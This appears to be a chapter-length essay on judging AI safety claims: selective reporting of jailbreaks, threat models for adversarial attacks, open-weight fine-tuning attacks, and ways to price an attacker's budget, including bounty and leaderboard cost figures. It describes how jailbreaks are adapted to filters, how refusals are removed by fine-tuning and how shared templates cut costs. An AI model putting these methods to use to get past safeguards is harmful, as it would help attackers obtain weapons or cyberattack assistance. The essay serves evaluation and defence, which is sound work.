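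Leaving out attempts also distorts the likelihood ratio. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working on a weak system and a 5% chance on a strong one. If a team chooses one such attack in advance and it works, the result favours "weak" by 10 to 1. Now suppose the team tries 36 such attacks, which succeed or fail independently, and publishes one that worked. At least one success was almost certain if the system was weak, but it was also 84% likely if the system was strong, so the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. If the team also reported that the other 35 attacks had failed, the evidence would overwhelmingly favour "strong", because about 18 of the 36 would be expected to work on a weak system.

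Selection of this kind is Mayo's other objection to relying on likelihood ratios. Anyone who calculates the ratio from the published success alone gets 10 and can't see the mistake from the formula. Mayo recommends also reporting severity, because it depends on how the team arrived at its result. A strong system had only a 16% chance of surviving all 36 attacks, so the claim that the system is weak passes with a severity of 16%. An evaluator who knows about all the attempts can correct the ratio too, but only the team can supply that information.

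If the team didn't count its attempts, an evaluator can at least repeat the attack to see whether it succeeded by chance. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that success rates drop by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to work more than once.

Some test sets consist entirely of selected failures. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes tests of language understanding made by writing questions while interacting with a model and keeping the ones it got wrong. That model scores zero on the test whether it fails on half of all ordinary questions or on one in a million. Similar models will also do badly. Even a careful human could score zero on a test made this way, because people disagree about many of the answers and someone could collect only the questions on which that human differs from the majority. The score therefore cannot show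 how often a model fails. Researchers have nevertheless used such scores to describe what models can do. Bowman's examples include a claim by Talmor and colleagues, based on one of these test sets, that language models do not take negation into account.

Bowman also objects to using the failures of old models as evidence about new ones. In 2017 Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to a reading test, and the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same test, but later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems. Bowman fears that researchers will lose credibility by doing this. A company that can see its system working well has little reason to listen when the same researchers warn that the system causes harm.

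### Whether another jailbreak is worth publishing

If most attacks work on most models, many papers announcing a new attack contain little evidence about safety. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025) compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to label photographs slightly more accurately than their rivals, and distinguishes discovering a new vulnerability from finding a better way to exploit a known one. Researchers already know that role-play can get models to answer forbidden requests, so another fictional scenario that does the same adds almost nothing to what they know.

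Rando asks authors either to study new kinds of product or to attack systems that their developers claim are robust, using requests that the developers' policies forbid. An attack is less likely to succeed against a system with a good claim to be robust, so a success there is more likely to be informative. A slightly altered attack that gets past a patch is not informative, because researchers already expect patches to leave the underlying weakness in place.

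*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack papers are easier to publish than defence papers. An attack paper can show a trusted system failing, while a defence paper has to argue that a method withstands every attack its authors tried, and a later attack may still defeat that method. If attacks are easier to publish, the number of published jailbreaks for a model may reflect how many people attacked it more than how weak it is.

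Colleagues replied to Rando that even incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer these people to work on more promising problems. Colleagues also replied that systems are becoming more robust in practice. Rando accepts this too, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which are harder for outsiders to evaluate.

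A more practical argument for new attacks is that developers can train models on them. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful different types of attack are for this purpose. It put examples of one type at a time into a defensive prompt for Llama-3-8B and measured how much safer the model became. Success rate was a poor guide to usefulness, with a correlation of 0.215 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model but were the second most useful for defence, while the most successful type came seventh. With only about ten types of attack, the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. The study supports the idea that attacks, even of a familiar type, can help defenders, but it gives no reason to value a slightly higher success rate.

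New attacks can also provide a check on developers, who have an interest in finding their own models safe. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that independent testers find problems that internal evaluations miss. It describes a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the organisers told participants what the model was for and what was within scope. Participants had to submit statistically valid reports instead of isolated examples, and an independent panel settled disputes about the reports.

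## Restricting the attacker: how to write and defend a threat model

Participants in the DEF CON event knew what was in scope before they attacked anything. A threat model likewise defines the scope of a safety claim by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions. These choices can determine whether a given failure refutes the claim, so a developer should be able to justify each one.

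### Goal, knowledge and access

A *targeted* attack on an image classifier succeeds only if it produces a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. An *untargeted* attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success. Sometimes only one kind of mistake helps the attacker. For example, people who write malicious software want a virus scanner to pass it as harmless, and gain nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program.

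Stating the attacker's goal also helps show whether the classifier is the weak point. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses a popular example in which someone subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Anyone with that goal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A classifier that resists subtle changes would therefore do little to stop this attacker, and designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

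A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A secret list of numbers fails the second condition if the developer adds the same list to every output, because an attacker who knows one original output can find the list by subtraction. Using new random numbers for each output avoids this weakness.

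The white-box assumption can be too cautious. Gilmer and colleagues mention a social network that might ban people the first time they upload a forbidden picture, which would leave an attacker very few tries. But a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one. If a paper reports that a defence holds up better against the more powerful attacker, the tests with that attacker were too weak. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern *hardness inversion*.

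Choosing what an attacker can do is separate from choosing what the attacker knows. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) let their attacker see inside the model but restrict how the attacker can use it. The attacker sends one message and receives one reply, and cannot write the opening words of that reply, remove the developer's standing instructions, or change the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

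A threat model should also specify who moves first. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds the system, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender moves first, attackers can design an attack for that defence. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that a total of 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Attackers can usually study a system after its release, so it is safer to assume that the defender moves first.

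### Five sets of permitted actions

Gilmer and colleagues divide attackers by what they may submit to the system:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally, past a copyright detector |
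| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor who wears a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer whose email must still advertise the product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The streamer does not need to hide the changes, because the viewers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen. The visitor's disguise has to look like a real, uncovered face, but it can be anyone's, since the guards do not know who is banned. Without guards, the visitor could submit anything, as the thief can. Unlike the streamer, the spammer can write the email from scratch. Most jailbreaks can also be written from scratch.

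Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find one. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, which are easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle change does not work, they can try an obvious one.

### The limit of ε per pixel

Most research on defending image classifiers assumed an attacker who is given a picture and can change it only slightly, commonly by at most ε in the brightness of any pixel. Gilmer and colleagues found this limit or a similar one in well over fifty papers.

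Researchers used the ε limit mainly because it was convenient. If ε is small, an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers can score any number of attacks without asking people to label the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced this way of measuring robustness, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. But Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, report that the best defences mostly trained the classifier on the ε limit directly, and that their robustness did not extend to other kinds of change.

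The best defence then known for the handwritten digits of MNIST was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was tested against an attacker who could make any change that left the digit readable. The attacker fooled the classifier on every picture by changing only the background pixels. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could also cause an error by drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which took a median of six tries.

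The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes many of the brightness values by a large amount. An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to change anything, since every classifier Gilmer and colleagues surveyed made some mistakes on ordinary pictures. Many defences against small changes cause more of these mistakes, which helps this attacker. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison they reproduce, a hardened classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

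Carlini and colleagues accept that the ε limit does not match real threats, but defend it as a rule precise enough for careful research. They argue that any robust system should at least withstand small changes, because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

The argument is sound if the realistic attacker can also make those small changes. The streamer can, because anyone editing a video file controls every pixel. The visitor in disguise cannot set individual pixels in the camera's picture, so a failure at a small ε is weaker evidence about that attacker. A classifier that fails at a small ε is probably unfit for use against the streamer, but the MNIST result shows that one that passes may be unfit too.

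### A contest that dropped the limit

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest without any ε. The defender submits a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or gives no answer. Attackers get the program, its training code and its weights, and may submit any picture they like. The defender loses if the program makes even one confident error, such as answering "bicycle" when everyone on a human panel agrees that the picture clearly shows a bird. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

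The panel removes the need for ε. An attacker who replaces every pixel in a picture of a bird to make a picture of a bicycle gains nothing, because the panel labels the submitted picture and ignores where it came from. But people have to look at every attack, so the proposal limited each team to ten a day. It also needed a task on which people nearly always agree, and many requests to a chatbot are harder to judge than a picture of a bird.

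Even this contest has a threat model. The program has to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, but it may decline to answer any picture from an attacker. A program that declined whenever someone tampered with a picture could therefore win. The rules cover attackers who want a confident mistake, but not those who want to stop the program from answering. Within that scope, the defender makes the most ambitious kind of safety claim, that no clear picture causes a confident error, so a single failure is enough to lose.

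### Limits on unnatural text

Some of the most successful automated attacks on language models produce strings of text that no person would write. Boreiko and colleagues therefore restrict how unusual the attacker's text may be. They took a collection of a trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and counted how often each token follows each other token. From these counts they estimate P(b|a), the probability that the next token is b if the current one is a. They add one to every count so that a pair missing from the collection does not get a probability of zero. The *perplexity* of eight tokens w₁ to w₈ is

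(1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇))^(1/7).

Bigram perplexity is the geometric mean of how surprising each token is after the one before it. The perplexity of the attacker's text must stay below 38,276 in every run of eight tokens, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. A neural network could also measure perplexity, but counts of token pairs give the same measure for every model, and anyone can see which pairs raised the score.

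Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks with 300 harmful requests on each of ten models. With no limit on the attacker, the strongest attack succeeded on 89% of requests on average. A filter stopped almost all of these jailbreaks when the attack had not been adapted to it. After the team adapted the attack to the filter, the attack succeeded on 82% of requests. A developer who had tested only the original version would have thought the filter was a nearly complete defence.

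A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. When the threshold was set to block 5% of ordinary text, the adapted attack rarely succeeded on more than a quarter of requests in a 50-request test on an older model, Llama 2 7B. At the looser setting, it had succeeded on about 60%. Even the looser filter blocks far more requests in some other languages than in English, because the collection was officially all English. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

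Attackers have no reason to write natural text unless they have to get past a filter that rejects unnatural text. Limiting them to natural text is therefore realistic only if the company that runs the model uses such a filter. For a company without one, the relevant figure is 89%.

### Models that anyone can retrain

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Some developers publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most restrictions on the attacker then no longer hold. Users can switch off any separate filter, nobody can monitor what they ask, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.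 OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights.

Users can also remove a model's refusals by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples they choose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case tests to cover all possible changes to the model, including compressing it or merging it with another, and notes that current safeguards typically fail against at least some of them. Many users lack the skill or motive to make such changes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but a determined attacker may have both. The same report warns that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A threat model for a closed model may therefore have to allow the attacker to test attacks on a similar open model first.

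It still makes sense to restrict the threat model to attackers who want a model that works. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. These attacks could still push every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Without this limit, the search for the highest harmfulness score sometimes ruined the model. One model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

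Researchers usually measure resistance to fine-tuning in steps or tokens. A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of text. Most safeguards that developers add after the main training fail within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did much better by removing text related to biological weapons before training began. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text. But the filtered models could still use an answer contained in a passage supplied with the question. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

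In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen this kind of filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical text and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting some of it. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo the combination, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed to undo filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that both amounts are small.

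These numbers are hard to compare across studies. Filtering alone withstood about 3,000 times as many tokens in *Deep Ignorance* as in *DETER*, but the models differed in size and subject, and the studies tested them differently. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to biology questions, while *DETER* stopped the attack as soon as the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. *DETER* also searched for the training settings that worked fastest for the attacker, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used one fixed learning rate.

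Steps are no better as a unit, because their size varies between papers. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld all viral examples from the models' training data, then fine-tuned the models. Each step used about 262,000 tokens, eight times as many as a step in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning restored the lost abilities almost completely, for about $80 or less even for the largest model.

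O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can easily run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get. In all three studies, the attacker already had the data. If real attackers don't, a limit on data would describe them better than a limit on steps, though nobody yet knows how much data they would need or how good it would have to be.

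### Judging whether a restriction is fair

Developers should decide how to restrict the attacker before the test. If a developer tries ten attacks, finds that three succeed, and then writes a threat model that excludes those three, the result has no severity by Mayo's standard, because any system would pass a test set up this way. The developer can make a narrower claim, but that claim needs a new test in which attackers can try anything it covers.

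A restriction should also reflect a real limit on attackers, and the developer should be able to say what causes it. For example, a developer might assume that attackers can make only a few queries because it bans people who upload forbidden pictures, which is a reason an evaluator can check. Some papers on detecting malicious software let the attacker make only small changes to a randomly chosen malicious program. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible because people who write such software can change as much of it as they like.

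A restriction on the attacker can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Hossain and colleagues tested some defences against a weakened attacker, who could fine-tune for at most 64 steps on data of which only 2% was harmful. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on its customers' data could cap the number of steps and screen the data, so its attackers might face limits like these, but nobody can impose them on a person who has downloaded a model's weights.

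Finally, the restriction should not simply be chosen to match what the defence can stop. Against the weakened attacker, one defence cut the harmfulness score of the model Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. When the same team lifted the limits, the model scored 0.82 or higher under every version of the two defences they had tuned. A paper that reported only the first result would have described a striking success. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers break the same kinds of defence within several hundred. Restrictions chosen to suit the defence may partly explain this gap. One safeguard, which Gilmer and colleagues recommend for images, is to keep some types of change out of the defence's training and use them only in the final test.

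### Failures outside the threat model

A failure outside the threat model does not disprove the claim. For example, misclassifying an MNIST digit with a line drawn across it does not disprove a claim about changes of up to 0.3. But the failure may show that the claim covers the wrong attackers, so the evaluator has to ask whether real attackers could do the same thing. Anyone trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter can draw a line on it, so a filter guaranteed only against changes of up to 0.3 would need a broader claim and a new test.

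Suppose a developer claims that nobody can get detailed help with biological weapons through its chat service in forty hours of trying. A researcher with a copy of the weights then removes the model's refusals in one hour. The developer's claim may still be true. If the weights are secret and well guarded, the claim is still useful, and the researcher's result is mainly a reason to keep guarding them. If the developer has published the weights, the claim is not useful, because an attacker can download the model instead of using the chat service.

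## Setting and measuring the attacker's budget

The claim in that example was about an attacker with forty hours. Without such a limit, a threat model allows unlimited tries, and a failure found after a year counts as much as one found in an hour. To set the limit, a developer has to estimate how many resources an attack on the system takes and how many the attackers in question have.

### Security stated as a cost

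People who protect computers, messages and valuables have long made such estimates. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, discussed comparing the *work factor*, the effort needed to get around a protection, with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need 26 days to try them all, but a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

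Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Guessing passwords takes a predictable amount of effort because the attacker works through a list. Many other protections fail only when someone finds a mistake in them, and it is very hard to estimate how long that search will take. Looking for a jailbreak is a search of this kind, so evaluators have to measure the effort it takes.

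Cryptographers can sometimes calculate the cost from both sides. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes a theorem about the CBC MAC, a method of attaching a short code to a message so that the recipient can tell if anyone has altered it. An attacker who computes for time t and sees q correctly coded messages can forge a new one with a probability of at most

ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l

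Here n is the length of a message in blocks, l is the number of bits in a block, and ε measures the weakness of the underlying cipher against an attacker with about that much time. With 64-bit blocks and one-block messages, the second term is about 1 in 6 million after a million messages and 16% after a billion. A known attack works after about 2^(l/2) messages, or 4 billion in this case. The proof shows that forgery is unlikely well below that number, so there is little doubt about how many messages an attacker needs.

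For language models, evaluators can estimate the budget an attacker needs only from known attacks. The budget of the best known attack is an upper limit on the minimum needed, because someone may later find an attack that needs less, and no theorem provides a lower limit.

Safe makers have the same problem and deal with it by timing people who try to break in. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* requires safes holding small quantities of the most tightly controlled drugs to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes and lock manipulation for 20 man-hours. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft device testing and certification* describes test levels for home gun safes. At the lowest, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with common hand tools. At the next, two technicians attack it for ten minutes with carbide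 drills and other more aggressive tools. These ratings specify the people, tools and time, and are not taken as a promise that the safe cannot be opened.

### What each unit leaves out

For AI systems, the simplest unit is the query. Queries are easy to count, and they matter to a company that monitors its service because each one is another chance to notice the attacker. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build a score on this idea. A success on the first query counts as 1, and a success after K more queries counts as

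1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where N is the largest number of extra queries allowed. Their results show how hard it is to put a fair price on a query. One attack, limited to 20 steps, lost a fifth of its success rate under this formula, falling from 60% to 48% on one model. Another, limited to 250 steps, lost only about 15% of its success rate, even though its successes took more than 180 steps on average. It lost less because each attack's steps were compared with its own limit.

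An attacker can also keep the number of queries low by preparing unobserved on a private copy of a similar model. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, includes this preparation but leaves out human thought. An expert who thinks for a week and then types one successful message has used almost no compute.

Money is the easiest unit to compare with what an attacker can afford, but the amount depends on what the model's provider charges. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak and one company charges ten times as much per query, finding a jailbreak will cost ten times as much on that company's model. A price cut would lower the model's measured security without any change to its safeguards.

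Expert hours, which include time spent thinking as well as typing, are the closest equivalent to the rating of a safe. The result of an hour's work depends on who the expert is, which attacks they already know, and what software is available. The way hours are counted also varies. A TL-30 safe must resist tools for 30 minutes of net working time, according to the dealer Safe & Vault Store, but figures for AI systems often come without a definition of a working hour.

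### Expert hours in practice

The best-known figures of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported 10 minutes and 7 hours for two models released six months apart. On a single model, it reported 5 hours for one subject and 10 minutes for another. In December 2025, Davies reported that the team's times also varied by company, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours for the companies' newest models.

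Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". For example, the team broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a public attack, so the gap between that and the later model's 7 hours is partly the difference between reusing an attack and discovering one. The gap still matters to defenders, because real attackers can read about public attacks too. The institute's attackers have also become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, so a model that took them 7 hours to break in 2025 probably had a stronger defence than one that took them 7 hours two years earlier.

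An evaluator cannot guess the number of hours from a model's capability. In a public competition the institute ran with the company Gray Swan, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the large improvements to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

Anthropic's figures come from a much larger group of testers, whom it paid for successful attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports on four versions of a safeguard meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper calls a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

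| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None found by the paid testers |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None found |

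The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and their one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Anthropic estimated the total from its logs in five-minute blocks, whereas the 27-hour average for the oldest version comes from testers' own reports.

The final version has the lowest rate, but one jailbreak is too few to establish that it is the strongest. If it were as weak as the oldest version, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

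A footnote in the paper qualifies every "none found" in the table. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Although the hundreds of thousands of failed attempts were good evidence of what the paid testers could do, they were poor evidence of what these experts could do.

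### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the budget in dollars. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known jailbreaking techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

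To turn the results into a price, they imagine an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks in random order and stops at the first universal one. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Screen.** The attacker tries a candidate on 8 requests from one domain and discards it unless at least 4 succeed.
2. **Confirm.** The attacker tries each survivor on 103 requests, counting the first 8, and accepts it if at least 75% succeed. A standard statistical calculation gives 103 as the number needed to tell a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time.
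3. **Correct for near-duplicates.** If the successful candidates are mostly versions of one idea, the estimated cost goes up.
4. **Multiply.** The cost is the price per try, times the average number of tries per candidate, times the average number of candidates per success, times the correction for duplicates.

Suppose a try costs 2 cents, one candidate in 10 survives the screen, and one in 50 is universal. The average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries, so 50 candidates take 875 tries and cost $17.50. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 tries, and the same 50 would cost $103.

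Timm and colleagues base the correction on the overlap in techniques between each pair of candidates. If two candidates use four techniques each and have two in common, they share two of six techniques, an overlap of one third. If ten equally good jailbreaks all overlapped by a third, the correction would multiply the cost by 4, raising $17.50 to $70. If they had no techniques in common, the cost would stay the same.

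The correction makes sense for measuring how exposed a model is, because ten versions of one idea are one weakness, and a developer might fix them all at once. But for an attacker drawing from this particular pool, a near-copy is as useful as an original, so the corrected figure is too high.

The estimated costs by domain were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
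|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means no candidate was universal in that domain. The biological row may overstate the models' robustness, because the automatic judge missed a third of successful biological attempts when checked against human labels. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

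FAR.AI's summary gives average costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the cost of the random search divided by the number of different jailbreaks it found that were universal in at least one domain, 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. For someone who wants a single jailbreak for chemical weapons, the $102 and $307 figures are more relevant, because a jailbreak that works only for cyberattacks would be no use to them.

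The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Without the screen, the estimates rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok, in the four domains where it has an estimate, and to between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also varied the length and strictness of the screen, the success rate a jailbreak needed and other settings. Grok stayed the cheapest throughout, followed by Gemini.

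The attacker's skill matters more than most of these settings. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal in at least one domain for Grok and 231 for Gemini. At those rates, an expert would need one or two tries on average to find a combination that worked against Grok, while a random searcher would need about 16. Against Gemini, the expert would need about 2 and the random searcher about 56. The dollar figures exclude the expert's wages.

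The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the work of collecting and adapting the 67 techniques and writing software to combine them. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $102, so for that case Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not to estimate the price of an attack. The figures don't include the risk of losing an account, although a company might well close one after seeing hundreds of requests about nerve agents from the same customer.

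### What it means to find nothing

The "over $14,200" entries rest on the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut for tests in which nothing happened. Suppose a share p of all candidates are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random candidates include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If more than about 3/n of all possible candidates succeeded, a random search of n candidates would have at least a 95% chance of finding one that did. Finding none in 1,500 candidates would therefore put the share below about 0.2%. But the rule requires a random sample, and the red-teamer chose 500 of the candidates by hand. The 1,000 random ones alone give a limit of 0.3%.

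If at most one candidate in 500 works, a random searcher must try at least 500 on average. Timm and colleagues convert a lower limit of this kind into a dollar figure, $14,200. The limit applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker may spend less. With a success rate of exactly 0.2%, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 50 candidates.

The $14,200 figure is also the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology. It reflects the size of the test, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol or how far either is above the limit. Testing ten times as many candidates without success would have raised the figure about tenfold.

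The figure may be too high even for the imagined attacker. It is $14,200 with and without the screen, yet screening should save the most money against a robust model, where nearly every candidate fails after 8 tries instead of 103. The calculation seems to include the cost of all 103 tries for every candidate. An attacker who used the screen might test the same candidates for much less.

A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks would have cost too much to run across so many requests, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The lower limit is therefore least reliable for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the only models to which it applies in every domain.

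The same rule applies to hours of testing. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,736 hours would mean that one takes at least 580 hours on average. But an hour of work by Anthropic's paid testers was not equivalent to an hour by the outside experts who broke its earlier two-classifier version. The rule cannot correct for that difference, so its estimate applies only to the kind of search already carried out.

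FAR.AI uses its results more modestly in its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet version 1.0, a model's safeguards must be good enough that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the fixed type reliably gets usable help with the weapons and cyberattacks covered by the tests. This sets a small budget for the attacker, since a model only has to resist attacks that cheap automated search can find. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, but that failing it shows that the safeguards are behind the state of the art. Failure is good evidence of weakness because strong systems can pass. The tests found no universal jailbreak for the current models of two of the four companies, and those models used kinds of defence that developers have described publicly.

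### Shared jailbreaks and falling prices

An attacker can use a jailbreak that someone else paid to find, because a jailbreak is a piece of text, or a recipe for producing one, and its finder can give it away. A budget for one attacker does not account for this sharing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks collected from Anthropic's bounty programme, government testers and published research. Each is a template into which a user puts a new request, and applying it requires no language model. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and a thousand people use it, the search costs $14.20 per person.

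Davies's 10-minute figure excludes the work of discovering the attack, which someone else had already done. For a claim about ordinary users, the relevant budget may therefore be the time it takes to find and copy a public jailbreak, while the effort of discovering it matters mainly for the first attacker.

Developers can limit the damage by fixing jailbreaks that become public. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they adapted the underlying ideas. A shared jailbreak is much less useful if the developer finds and blocks it within a day than if this takes three months. A test that measures only the time to the first success doesn't capture this difference. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may be able to use it for longer.

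Attackers can also choose their target. Someone who cannot afford to break Claude Fable 5 may get the same help from Grok 4.5 for a hundredth of the price. The public's protection from a given kind of harm therefore depends on the cost of breaking the least secure model that is capable enough to help, however well the others are defended.

Automation is also reducing the effort needed to discover attacks. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) compares a new automated attack with earlier ones by counting the tokens and model calls used per success. The new attack needed several orders of magnitude fewer. Against most of its targets, it used fewer than 405 tokens per success, about a page of text, and it could often succeed in a single exchange. The most resistant target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took only about 1,400 tokens. That model dates from 2024, so the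 result does not show how many tokens it would take to break the best-defended models of 2026. The counts also exclude the work of inventing the attack.

When attempts are this cheap, blocking most of them may not add much to the cost of a successful attack. In *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a defence against attacks spread over several messages cut the average ASR from 74.9% to 14.5%. The attacker then needs about 7 attacks per success instead of 1.3, which makes each success about five times as expensive if failed attacks cost as much as successful ones. The extra attacks are a real obstacle if each one takes an expert a day, but a minor one if a program can run them for a few cents each. Miah and colleagues report the attacker's effort per success alongside the ASR, so readers can tell these cases apart.

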